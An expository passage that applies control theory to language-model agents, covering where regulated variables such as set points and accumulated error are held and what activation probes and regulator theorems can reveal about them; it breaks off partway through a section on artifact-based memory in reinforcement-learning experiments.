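# Regulated variables that language-model agents hold in context, memory or environment, and what activation probes can detect of them

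## What regulation is, and where a language-model agent can hold its state

A language-model agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that sends it text, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. People use such agents to write code, run experiments and operate equipment. Some of these jobs consist of keeping a quantity, such as a temperature, a stock level or a monthly budget, where it ought to be, which engineers and physiologists call regulation. Regulation needs the latest reading, the target and perhaps a record of past deviations from it. In an agent, these may be in the text the model receives, in a notes file, in the surrounding software or in the outside world.

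Where an agent holds its regulated variables matters to anyone who wants to monitor it from inside. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A probe can detect only information present in those numbers. No published study appears to have probed a language model for a variable while the model held that variable steady against outside influences in a live loop, so what a probe would detect in that setting has to be inferred from related evidence.

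### The control loop

Suppose an agent has to keep a closed box at 26 °C with a heater. Once a minute, it receives a thermometer reading and chooses a heater setting. Researchers have also tried this with a real box. The temperature is the regulated variable, which is a quantity that a system keeps near a target despite outside influences that push it away. The target, 26 °C, is the set point. The error is the current value minus the set point, so a box at 20 °C has an error of −6 °C. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a draught or an open lid, that would change the temperature if the agent did nothing.

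*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) reserves "regulated" for variables that a system senses and keeps within a narrower range than they would otherwise cover. Blood pressure is regulated in this sense. Heart rate is not, because the body has no sensor for it and changes it to hold blood pressure steady. The heater setting in the box is like heart rate, since the agent changes it freely to hold the temperature steady. The paper also lists five parts that a regulating system must contain, all of which the box has: a sensor (the thermometer), a source for the set point, something that compares the two, a controller that turns the error into a command, and an effector (the heater). The comparison and the command may happen inside the language model, but the definition doesn't require them to.

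A simple equation describes the box:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·a(t) + d(t)

Here x(t) is the temperature at step t, a(t) the heater setting, d(t) the disturbance, and b the number of degrees by which one unit of heating raises the temperature in one step. The setting counts from the power that just balances the box's ordinary heat loss, so a negative value means less heat than that. The simplest sensible rule for the agent pushes against the error in proportion to its size:

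a(t) = −k·(x(t) − r)

where r is the set point and k fixes how strongly the agent reacts. Put the rule into the first equation, subtract r from both sides, and write e(t) for the error x(t) − r. The result is

e(t+1) = (1 − b·k)·e(t) + d(t)

Without disturbances, each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk, so the error shrinks only if |1 − bk| < 1, that is, if 0 < bk < 2.

Suppose k = 1 and the box starts at 20 °C. With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 and the temperature goes 20, 23, 24.5, 25.25 and on towards 26. With a much stronger heater, b = 2.5, the factor is −1.5 and the temperature goes 20, 35, 12.5, with each swing wider than the last. In both cases the agent first reads 20 °C and requests 6 units of heat, and the model's text and activations at that moment are identical. The gain b is a property of the environment and depends on the heater's power and the size of the box. Regulation is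 therefore a property of the whole loop rather than of one model call, although theorems about regulators do constrain what a good controller has to contain.

If the lid is left ajar, so that the box loses an extra degree per step (d = −1), and b = 0.5 and k = 1 as before, the temperature settles at 24 °C. The agent requests the 2 units needed to cancel the loss only when the error is −2. Engineers remove this offset by making the controller respond to the accumulated error as well. The rule becomes a(t) = −k·e(t) − m·s(t), where s(t) is the sum of all errors before step t and m is a second constant. With m = 0.2, the box settles at 26 °C with s(t) at −10, which supplies the 2 units without any remaining error. Unlike the proportional rule, this rule depends on past errors, so their sum has to be stored somewhere.

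Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop in much the same way, as one equation for the system and one for its environment, and stresses that both hold at once. Solving them together shows that, in a working loop, the perceived value stays close to the reference value (his term for the set point) and the output mirrors the disturbance. When the agent controls the box well, the thermometer reading hardly moves, while the heater setting rises and falls with the draughts. The agent controls the perceived temperature, so if the thermometer reads two degrees high, the agent will hold the reading at 26 and the box at 24.

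### One step of an agent

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same sequence fits the heated box. The scaffold first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. The context consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. For the box, this would include an instruction to hold 26 °C, a description of a heater tool, and the readings to date. The server turns the text into tokens (word fragments, represented as integers). The network then computes activations for each token, layer by layer, and produces output tokens. The output is either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as setting the heater to 6. If it is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends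 the result to the context, and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

The loop equation maps fairly easily onto this sequence. The model supplies a(t), the world applies b and d(t) while the tool runs, and x(t+1) comes back as text.

Very little carries over inside the model from one round to the next. Bolin explains that Codex keeps every request stateless by sending the whole history each time, and does not use the available option to refer the server to an earlier response. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works the same way. According to its *Prompt caching* page, the model remembers nothing between requests, so the software re-sends the instructions, the project files it has loaded, and every earlier message and tool result. What the network computed about the temperature at minute five is not used at minute six unless the network computes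 it again from the same text.

The key-value cache is only an apparent exception, because the server can rebuild it from the prompt. When a transformer, the standard type of language model, processes a token, it uses two vectors for each earlier token at every layer, a key and a value. Servers store these activations to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and the stored copies can outlast a single call. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for developers who call its models directly, entries last five minutes by default or one hour on request, and each use renews that lifetime. Anthropic deletes them when it expires, and the server must then process the full prompt again. If a box agent checked its thermometer every ten minutes under the default setting, the cache would be gone each time, but the only effects would be higher charges and a delay.

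*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the text and weights together determine the entire key-value cache. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, the vector that each token's computation passes from layer to layer, and at the bottom layer that vector depends only on the token itself. The paper reports that six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters generated 30 tokens with and without the cache, and the tokens were identical in every case. These models are small, and the test always took the most probable next token, but the argument follows from the architecture and does not depend on size. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, recomputing a key also requires the token's position within the window.

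Deleting text from the context removes its influence, provided that the server recomputes what follows. Anthropic's caches match on exact prefixes, so a change anywhere in the prefix forces the server to recompute everything after it. If a scaffold cuts an old temperature reading out of the history, later activations carry no trace of it except through other text that mentions it. Some inference schemes save memory by dropping old entries from the cache and keeping newer ones. The network computed those newer entries while the old tokens were still visible, so they can retain a trace of the dropped text. Qasim and colleagues tested five such schemes and found that they also changed the model's behaviour, with output matching the full-cache output on only 5 to 28 per cent of tokens.

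### Carriers of state

A carrier is the place where a piece of state stays between one action and the next. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have moved capabilities from the model's weights to its context and then to the harness, and treats the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. Weights can supply a habitual set point, such as a trained tendency to keep rooms at 21 °C, but they stay fixed while the agent runs, so they cannot hold a current reading or a running total. The carriers below can all change or be lost during a run.

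| Item | Activations | Context | Scaffold memory | Scaffold code | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | An encoding of the reading, for the length of one call | The latest thermometer output | A logged reading, possibly out of date | A sensor value inside a running routine | The temperature of the box itself |
| Set point | An encoding of the instruction, for the length of one call | "Hold 26 °C" in the instructions | A target in a notes file or variable | A constant in the program | The dial of a thermostat on the heater |
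| Error | A difference the model computes in passing | A message such as "2 °C too cold" | A stored difference | A subtraction that runs before the model call | A lamp that lights when the box is cold |
| Accumulated error | A sum the model computes anew from visible readings | The list of past readings, or a total the model wrote down | A running total in a file or variable | A counter in a control routine | The position of a knob that the agent turns by steps |

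The knob can act as a memory even if nobody designed it to. Under the improved rule, the heater setting changes from one step to the next by −k·(e(t) − e(t−1)) − m·e(t−1), which depends only on the last two readings. If the agent's tool turns the knob by some amount, rather than setting it to a given position, the knob's position accumulates all the past corrections. The loop then removes the offset caused by the open lid, although neither the model nor the scaffold stores a total.

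Several carriers can hold copies of the same item, and the copies can disagree. Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and keeps them in memory. If someone edits that file during the session, say to change the target from 26 to 24, only the copy on disk changes. The agent keeps working towards 26 until it is restarted or a command clears or condenses the conversation.

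When a conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with something shorter. This process, known as compaction, can lose state. If a summary kept the target but dropped the list of readings, the agent could still apply the proportional rule but would lose the accumulated error. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. Codex also sends earlier reasoning back to the server in encrypted form. The context may therefore contain state that someone reading the transcript cannot inspect.

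Two systems from 2026 show how far state can move outside the model. CaveAgent, which Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, introduced, gives the model a Python session that stays alive between turns. The designers describe it with two separate update equations, one for the history in the prompt and one for the state of the session:

h(t) = LLM(x(t), h(t−1))

S(t) = Exec(c(t), S(t−1))

In these equations x(t) is the incoming query or observation (in place of the temperature above) and c(t) is the code that the model writes. A variable set in one turn is available in the next without the model repeating its value. By default the model is "blind" to the session, meaning that a value enters the prompt only if the code prints it, and the software rejects printouts above a length limit. If the heated box were controlled this way, the model could write one function that reads the thermometer,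 subtracts the target, updates a running total and sets the heater, then call it by name every minute. Regulation would continue while the context and the activations held the function's name but no temperature. Ran and colleagues also let a supervising agent place variables directly into another agent's session, so the target itself could change without any new text reaching the model that works towards it.

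They tested the design in a simulated smart home for 40 turns and inspected the session's variables directly instead of trusting the model's account of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished with 100 per cent correct, Gemini 3 Pro with 97.5, Kimi K2 with 90 and Qwen3 Coder with 77.5. The variables persist by design, so the differences in score reflect how well each model writes the code that updates them. The benchmark measures whether agents read, change and keep values across turns. Agents must be able to do this to regulate variables held in the session, but the benchmark does not test regulation against disturbances.

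The other system, described in *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026), is an agent that runs a long series of experiments to improve a score. It follows the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates written reasoning with tool calls. A stateless version puts the full record of past experiments into every prompt. The stateful version keeps that record in the scaffold, along with the best result so far and an iteration counter, and shows the model a short summary with the last five results. A separate step, CHECK, tests whether the score has crossed the user's threshold or the budget has run out, without using the language model. In the table's terms, the comparison with the target is in scaffold code and the long history is in scaffold memory.

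Jabbarvaziri, whose aim was to save tokens, ran both versions with Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 15 rounds of tuning a classifier, the stateful agent used about 2,500 tokens and the other version 24,500. Over 40 rounds of speeding up a program, they used 627,000 and 1,275,000. Result quality was comparable across three random seeds per condition, and Jabbarvaziri attributes the differences to noise. The two agents kept their history in different places, but an observer could not have told from performance alone which carrier held it.

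Control theorists disagree about where the reference signal is located. Manual control theory, an older school, places it in the human operator's environment. Marken argues that it belongs inside the organism, because the error is the difference between what the organism wants and what it gets. In an agent built from a model and a scaffold, the builder decides where the reference signal goes, and different builders choose different places.

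### What a probe measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the standard form of a linear probe, which with slightly changed letters is

ŷ = g(W·h + c)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, W and c are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a temperature, g can leave the number as it is. To build a probe for the box, an experimenter would record activations over many steps, pair each with the true temperature, fit W and c on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes close to tracking a running state in a bracket-matching task. It uses a separate probe at each layer to predict how many brackets remain open after each reasoning step, on a scale from 0 to 10, training on 80 per cent of the data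 and testing on the rest.

High probe accuracy means that the information is available in the activations in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes availability from causal use. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may succeed because it detects which word is present.

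Such confusions are especially likely in a control loop. If the set point is always 26, the error is the temperature minus 26, so shifting c by 26 turns a linear probe for one into a probe for the other. Under the proportional rule, the heater setting is −k times the error, so a probe for the model's upcoming command is also, up to scale, a probe for the error. The experimenter must vary the set point and the rule between runs to tell these variables apart. Good regulation makes this harder, because a temperature that stays within half a degree of its target provides little variation for training a probe.

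If the context contains the words "current reading 23.4 °C", we would expect a probe to recover 23.4. A probe adds something to the extent that it beats a text baseline, a predictor that receives only the transcript.

### Four separate questions

"Can probes detect regulation?" turns out to combine several questions, each with its own test.

- Decodability: can a probe read the variable from the activations while the text that states it is in the context? The test is a probe's accuracy next to that of a text baseline.
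- Persistence: can a probe still read the variable when that text is gone? If the server has recomputed the activations from what remains, success points to another carrier, such as a later remark by the model or an encrypted item. The experimenter also has to rule out guessing, since a probe that always answers "about 26" will do well on a well-regulated box.
- Dependence: does the action depend on the variable? The test is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system. One changes a stored target from 26 to 24, leaves everything else alone and watches the heater command.
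- Regulation: does the loop hold the variable steady? One opens the lid and compares the temperature with what the same open lid does when the heater setting stays fixed.

Marken takes the test for regulation from William James, who compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both appear to pursue a goal until something blocks the way. The filings stop at a card placed between them and the magnet, while Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet.

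Nearly any combination of answers is possible. If a fixed routine in the scaffold runs the heater and the language model only writes an hourly report on the box, the temperature is decodable from the model's activations because the reports mention it, and the loop holds it steady, but no heater command depends on the model. If an agent does everything right but its heater is unplugged, so that b = 0, the temperature is decodable and the command depends on it, but the box's temperature drifts with the room's. In the CaveAgent version of the box, the model issues the same function call at 20 °C as at 30 °C, and a probe on its activations would find neither number, although the box would stay at 26 °C.

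## What the regulator theorems say about internal models

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) offered a proof that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The paper comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. If its claim holds for language-model agents, an agent that holds a box at 26 °C contains a model of the box, and a probe on the agent's activations should find that model. Control theorists, philosophers and AI researchers have since proved related theorems or attacked the old ones, using "model" in different senses. None of their theorems specifies where in an agent the model has to be, so a probe on activations could miss it.

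### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three sets. S contains the possible states of the regulated system, each with a fixed probability. R contains the regulator's possible actions and Z the possible outcomes. An action r and a state s together determine the outcome, z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is a rule p(r | s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. Success means that the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by the entropy

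H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become less predictable. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z). By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulators choose their actions by a deterministic mapping h from the system's states, S, to the regulator's actions, R.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes does r₁ and sometimes r₂, that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂, and that z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. If the regulator chose r₁ slightly more often in s and r₂ slightly less often, z₁ would become more probable and z₂ less probable. This would widen the gap between their probabilities and lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the original regulator was not optimal. All the actions that an optimal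 regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. One can keep a single action for each state without changing any outcome, which makes the regulator a function from states to actions.

Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to the simplest good regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. If a box has two identical heaters, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them does exactly as well as one that always uses the left heater, but the coin-tosser's action is not a function of the box's state. Conant and Ashby admit that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out this limit in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, crediting earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth.

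The mapping h is also a "model" only in a loose sense. The proportional rule from the previous section, which sets the heater to −k times the error, is such a mapping, and so is the rule "always set the heater to 6". In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), the most detailed attack on these theorems, the philosopher Imran Thobani gives the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest optimal regulator is then a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of anything, but we can't learn the hole's location from it. Thobani also observes that minimal entropy need not mean a good outcome. For example, a box stuck at 40 °C has an entropy of zero.

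Conant and Ashby hoped that their result would found a "theoretical neurology", in which experimenters could know what a brain must contain before they looked. The argument for probes makes the same inference about activations instead of neurons. It fails because the theorem covers only the relation between states of the world and actions, not the processing in between. If a network chooses the heater setting, its activations must distinguish temperatures for which it chooses different settings. This is true whether or not the network regulates well, so the theorem adds no prediction about activations.

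### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby considered controllers that react only to errors inferior to those that detect a disturbance before it causes an error. For example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in the skin detect cold air before it affects the blood. Control theorists asked what a controller needs in order to bring the error to zero when the error is its only input.

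Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, answered this for linear systems, whose equations only add variables and multiply them by constants, as the box's do. They required regulation to survive small changes in the system's parameters, such as a heater weakening with age. They proved that any controller that achieves this needs feedback of the regulated variable and a model, inside the feedback loop, of the process that generates the targets and disturbances. For the box, this means a model of the draughts and the sunshine. The principle does not require a model of the box itself, but the controller's reactions must suit the box well enough to keep the loop stable.

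Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, later gave a version that drops linearity and uses only sets and functions. It divides the world into a controller, a plant (the thing to be controlled) and an exosystem, which is the outside source of targets and disturbances. Four assumptions are needed:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it settles into a pattern that the exosystem dictates.
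- In that pattern the error is zero.
- The outside affects the controller only through the error, so that while the error is zero the controller's next state depends on its present state alone.
- Different histories of the exosystem leave different traces in the controller.

Write w for the state of the exosystem, γ(w) for the controller state that accompanies it once regulation is perfect, and α_E and α_C for the rules that take the exosystem and the controller from one step to the next. The conclusion is that

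α_C(γ(w)) = γ(α_E(w))

and that γ never sends two exosystem states to the same controller state. The controller then runs a faithful copy of the exosystem. A further theorem derives the dependence on error alone from the requirement that regulation survive changes in the parameters.

While the error is zero, the error signal carries no information about the disturbance, yet the controller has to keep cancelling the disturbance. It must therefore produce the cancelling signal from something it already has. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) defines a regulator as having the internal model property if it can generate every control signal it might need while the error is identically zero. The controller needs a stored number to cancel a constant disturbance, and something that oscillates with a 24-hour period to cancel one that rises and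 falls with the time of day.

### An integrator in a notes file

Suppose that the sun shines on the heated box and adds one degree per minute (d = 1), that one unit of heating raises the temperature by one degree (b = 1), and that the agent uses the proportional rule with k = 0.5. The loop equation then gives

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + 1

If the box starts at the target, the error goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, so the box settles at 28 °C. The open lid caused the same kind of offset in the other direction.

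Adding a constant to the rule to cancel the sun, a(t) = −0.5·e(t) − 1, removes the offset without any memory, but only when d = 1. If the sun strengthens to d = 2, the error settles at 2 again. No rule that uses only the current error can hold the error at zero in both cases, because it gives the same command whenever the error is zero, while d = 1 requires a command of −1 and d = 2 requires −2.

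Now let the agent keep a notes file with the running total of its past errors. In this example m stands for that total. After each reading the agent adds the latest error to the file, and its rule becomes

a(t) = −0.5·e(t) − 0.1·m(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + e(t)

The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and the command then equals the required −1 only if m = 10. The loop reaches this point when it starts from an empty file. The error climbs to 1.65 at the third step while the total builds up, then stays within 0.1 of zero from the twelfth step on.

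The file satisfies the internal model principle to the letter. The exosystem is the sun, whose rule is d(t+1) = d(t). When the error is zero, the rule for the file is m(t+1) = m(t), which is the same rule. Each strength of sunshine has its own total, m = 10·d, so that a file containing 20 corresponds to two degrees per minute. The component that the theorem requires is a number in a text file. If someone removes the file and the agent can no longer keep a total, the error returns to 2. (Resetting the number to zero while the agent goes on adding to it causes only a passing disturbance, since the total builds up again.)

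Nothing in the theorem places this number in the neural network. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), who restate the principle in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define the controller simply as a set of states with a rule for updating them from the state of the plant. A network, its scaffold and a notes file can together fit that description. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen show that a robust controller can even be split in two, with one part that contains the internal model and a separate part that stabilises the loop. In the box agent, the file and the rule for updating it could be one part and the network the other. (The artifact theorem, which belongs with the reinforcement-learning experiments, deals more directly with memory kept in the surroundings.)

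The principle can predict something about activations if we add facts about how the agent is built. Suppose the network writes the heater setting each minute as an absolute number. At rest, the latest reading is 26 °C however strong the sun is, but the correct setting is −1 for one strength and −2 for another. The activations that produce the setting must therefore differ between the two cases, and a probe that reads the upcoming setting also reads the disturbance. However, the transcript contains the same information. Either the scaffold has pasted the total into the context, or the context contains the past readings, from which anyone can work out the total. The earlier heater settings are probably there too.

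Even this prediction does not apply to two designs from the previous section. Once the system has settled, an agent that calls a script to run the heater and an agent that turns a knob in steps each issue the same command however strong the sunshine is.

The requirement also applies only when the error must go to zero. Wonham notes that error feedback alone can make the error small if the controller reacts strongly enough. In the box, the proportional rule leaves an error of d/(b·k). With k = 1.9, the error would settle at about 0.53 degrees without any memory, though k would be uncomfortably close to 2, where the loop stops being stable. If the user accepts a box that stays within a degree of 26, the agent need not contain an internal model of the sun.

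An integrator's value may stop matching the disturbance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of control and learning for machines that act in the world, notes that integral action can fail when an actuator reaches its limit. If the heater is already off and the box is still too warm, the error persists and the total in the file keeps growing. The total then depends on how long the heater has been at its limit as well as on how strong the sun is, so it can't be read as 10·d.

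### Does the component deserve to be called a model?

Thobani accepts the mathematics of the internal model principle but argues that its definition of a model is far too permissive. His example is a bicycle with a suspension spring riding over bumps that gradually flatten out. The terrain is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each ground height corresponds to a different spring length, and the length changes in step with the ground, so the spring meets Wonham's criteria for an internal model. But the spring doesn't predict anything, since its length matches the terrain only because the terrain is pressing on it.

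A defender could reply that a true model must keep matching the world after the world stops affecting it. Thobani therefore offers another example, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave flings the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. No wave touches the rock again. The rock is slightly radioactive, and its steady emissions make it a clock. Its position shows which kind of wave came first and its clock shows how many have come since, so the two together determine the current wave. If we sort the rock's states into those that occur with high waves and those that occur with low waves, the sorted states match the sea perfectly. But the match comes entirely from the sorting, which requires us to know the waves already.

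This should worry anyone who trains probes, since probes are built to find such mappings. Suppose sunshine on the box follows a regular daily pattern and the context contains a timestamp. A probe trained to predict the sunshine could succeed by reading the encoded time and learning the daily pattern itself, even if the agent had never used the time.

Thobani's own criterion is that an agent must use a model's variables to make predictions about the target system, in a way that helps explain the agent's success. The total in the notes file meets this criterion fairly well. The total multiplied by −0.1 is the correction for the sunshine in the coming minute, and the agent's success depends on it. If someone changes the entry from 10 to 20, the box cools to 24.35 °C before it recovers. One could object that the rule makes no explicit forecast, and Thobani leaves a full account of "use" for later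 work.

Applying the criterion to a network requires both an accurate probe and an intervention on the encoded quantity. The criterion doesn't imply that the network contains such a quantity. Thobani concludes that neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor the internal model principle is evidence that regulators need genuine models.

For the same kind of case, Virgo and colleagues instead keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but make the model part of an observer's interpretation of the agent. In their framework, an agent has a set of states, a rule that picks an action based on its current state, and a rule that updates the state after each sensor reading. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the system never leaves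 once it is in it.

The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. In state x, the agent's belief is that the environment is in one of the states that accompany x in that collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after an action and a sensor reading, the new belief never excludes an environment state that was still possible given the old belief. The beliefs also imply that the goal is always satisfied. They show that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it can be interpreted this way. The theorem assumes neither linearity nor full observation of the environment.

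For the notes-file agent, the joint states with a temperature of 26 °C and m = 10·d form a set that the system never leaves. An observer can therefore interpret a file entry of 10 as the belief that the sun adds one degree per minute, and an entry of 20 as the belief that it adds two. If any temperature from 26 to 28 °C counts as good, the agent without a file also stays in the good range when d = 1, so the theorem again lets an observer attribute to it the belief that the sun adds one degree per minute. But this agent has that belief in every state it can be in, and no part of it stores the number.

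Virgo and colleagues call such interpretations trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and is interpreted as having one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. Baltieri and colleagues had earlier connected the same idea to control theory by showing that an internal model in Wonham's sense can always be interpreted in terms of beliefs that observations never change. This fits the reasoning above, since a controller with zero error gets no new information from its sensor.

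The theorem is hard to apply to activations because the observer also decides where the agent ends. If the agent includes the network, scaffold and file, the belief about the sun is in the file. If the agent is the network alone, in the version that calls a script, it does the same thing every minute, as a doorstop does. Even when the network's states vary, the theorem guarantees only that some assignment of beliefs to states exists. A linear probe can find that assignment only if it is simple, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

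### World models recovered from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. "World model" is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it strictly, for an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.

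The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose that low heat at 26 °C has a 30 per cent chance of taking the box to 27 °C. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button and then, over 100 trials of low heat at 26 °C, reach 27 °C at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and reach 27 °C more than k times. A competent agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large, and it switches at around k = 30. The switching point divided by 100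 is an estimate of the probability, which we obtain without looking inside the agent. The error of the estimate obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3, goals of depth up to 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.065. It shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. Both extensions matter for language-model agents, which usually sample their outputs and see only what their tools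 report. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate δ below one half.

These theorems define a model more strictly than the older ones, because the extracted probabilities must be close to the true ones. We can still infer little from them about the agent that controls the box, which has one goal and a proportional rule that uses only the current reading. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every single-step goal and still reveal nothing about any individual transition probability, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. They infer that such short-sighted agents do not need a world model.

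*General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the paper by Richens and colleagues, compares the extraction method with probing. For a capable agent in the box that could pursue many goals, the method would recover a model from the agent's policy, without using its activations. The information needed to recover the model is spread across the agent's choices under many different goals. A probe reads the activations from one call with one goal, and the theorem doesn't imply that those activations encode P(s′ | s, a). Nor does it show that the agent uses such a model to plan. If the agent includes a scaffold with a simulator in it, the simulator also contributes to the policy.

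A probe could find knowledge that an agent's choices hide, since an agent may know its environment well but plan badly. But whoever trains the probe supplies the labels, so it can be unclear, as with the rock on the beach, whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. The theorem concerns the rules by which the environment changes. It doesn't imply anything about whether or how the agent encodes the current temperature, the set point or the error, which are mostly what someone monitoring regulation would want to read.

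### Regulation as compression

Another theorem dispenses with probabilities over states and with Wonham's division of the world. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that exchange signals. He measures complexity by K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. A good regulator makes the record of the regulated variable simpler than it would be with the regulator switched off. The size of the improvement is

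Δ = K(record without R) − K(record with R)

Ruffini also defines what the two programs have in common,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

This is the number of bits saved by describing world and regulator together instead of separately. In his terms, a regulator contains a model of the world if M(W:R) is greater than zero. The main theorem concerns someone who sees the simple record and tries to guess which pair of programs produced it, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any candidate pair,

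P(W, R | record) ≤ C·2^M(W:R)·2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. Every bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves the upper limit on that pair's probability. If a regulator produces a large improvement, then explanations in which it shares almost nothing with its world become very unlikely.

This measure can miss successful regulation, as the sunny box shows. With no control, the error goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the box would pass 100 °C after 74 minutes if the equation held that far. A very short program can print that sequence, so K is already tiny without the regulator. The sequence under the proportional rule is equally easy to print, so the improvement Δ is close to zero even though the regulator keeps the box from overheating. Ruffini advises choosing a record that is not trivially simple when the regulator is off. Irregular sunshine would provide a more complex record.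 No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software to obtain upper limits on it.

When Δ is large, the theorem supports a conclusion about R as a whole program. Ruffini stresses that it does not depend on the regulator's architecture, and that the shared information need not be a working replica of anything. His example is a household thermostat that switches the heating on or off. It has no integrator, so the temperature cycles around the target and never meets the internal model principle's standard of exact regulation. But its switching rule fits a room that warms when the heating is on, which is enough to count as a compressed model of the room in Ruffini's sense. In a language-model agent, the corresponding information could be in the trained weights or in a few lines of scaffold code. Either would satisfy the theorem, even if a probe found no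 trace of the room in the activations.

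## Reinforcement-learning experiments in which the surroundings serve as memory

The regulator theorems don't settle where a controller keeps the information it needs. An agent may need less memory of its own if its surroundings keep a trace of what happened. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem to this effect and tested the idea on small reinforcement-learning agents that search a grid for a goal. The experimenters could add or remove a visible trace in the grid and measure how large an agent had to be to do well in each case.

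### Artifacts and the reduction theorem

Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation occurred earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. She can see a folded page (A), an unfolded page (B) or something unrelated (C). Whenever she sees A, she must have seen B before, so A is an artifact of B.

Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history H, which consists of m observations and the actions taken between them. If H contains an artifact, there is a history H′ with only m − 1 observations such that

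I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′)

Here O(t+1) is the next observation, and I(X; Y) is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the full one.

To prove this, one deletes the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. If that observation occurred k steps ago, the information in the full history splits into two parts:

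I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′) + I(O(t+1); O(t−k) | H′)

The last term is the information the deleted observation would add to H′. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which implies the deleted observation. Alice can cross "unfolded page" out of her diary because "folded page" implies it. If her history contains several artifacts that guarantee different earlier observations, she can cross out one entry for each.

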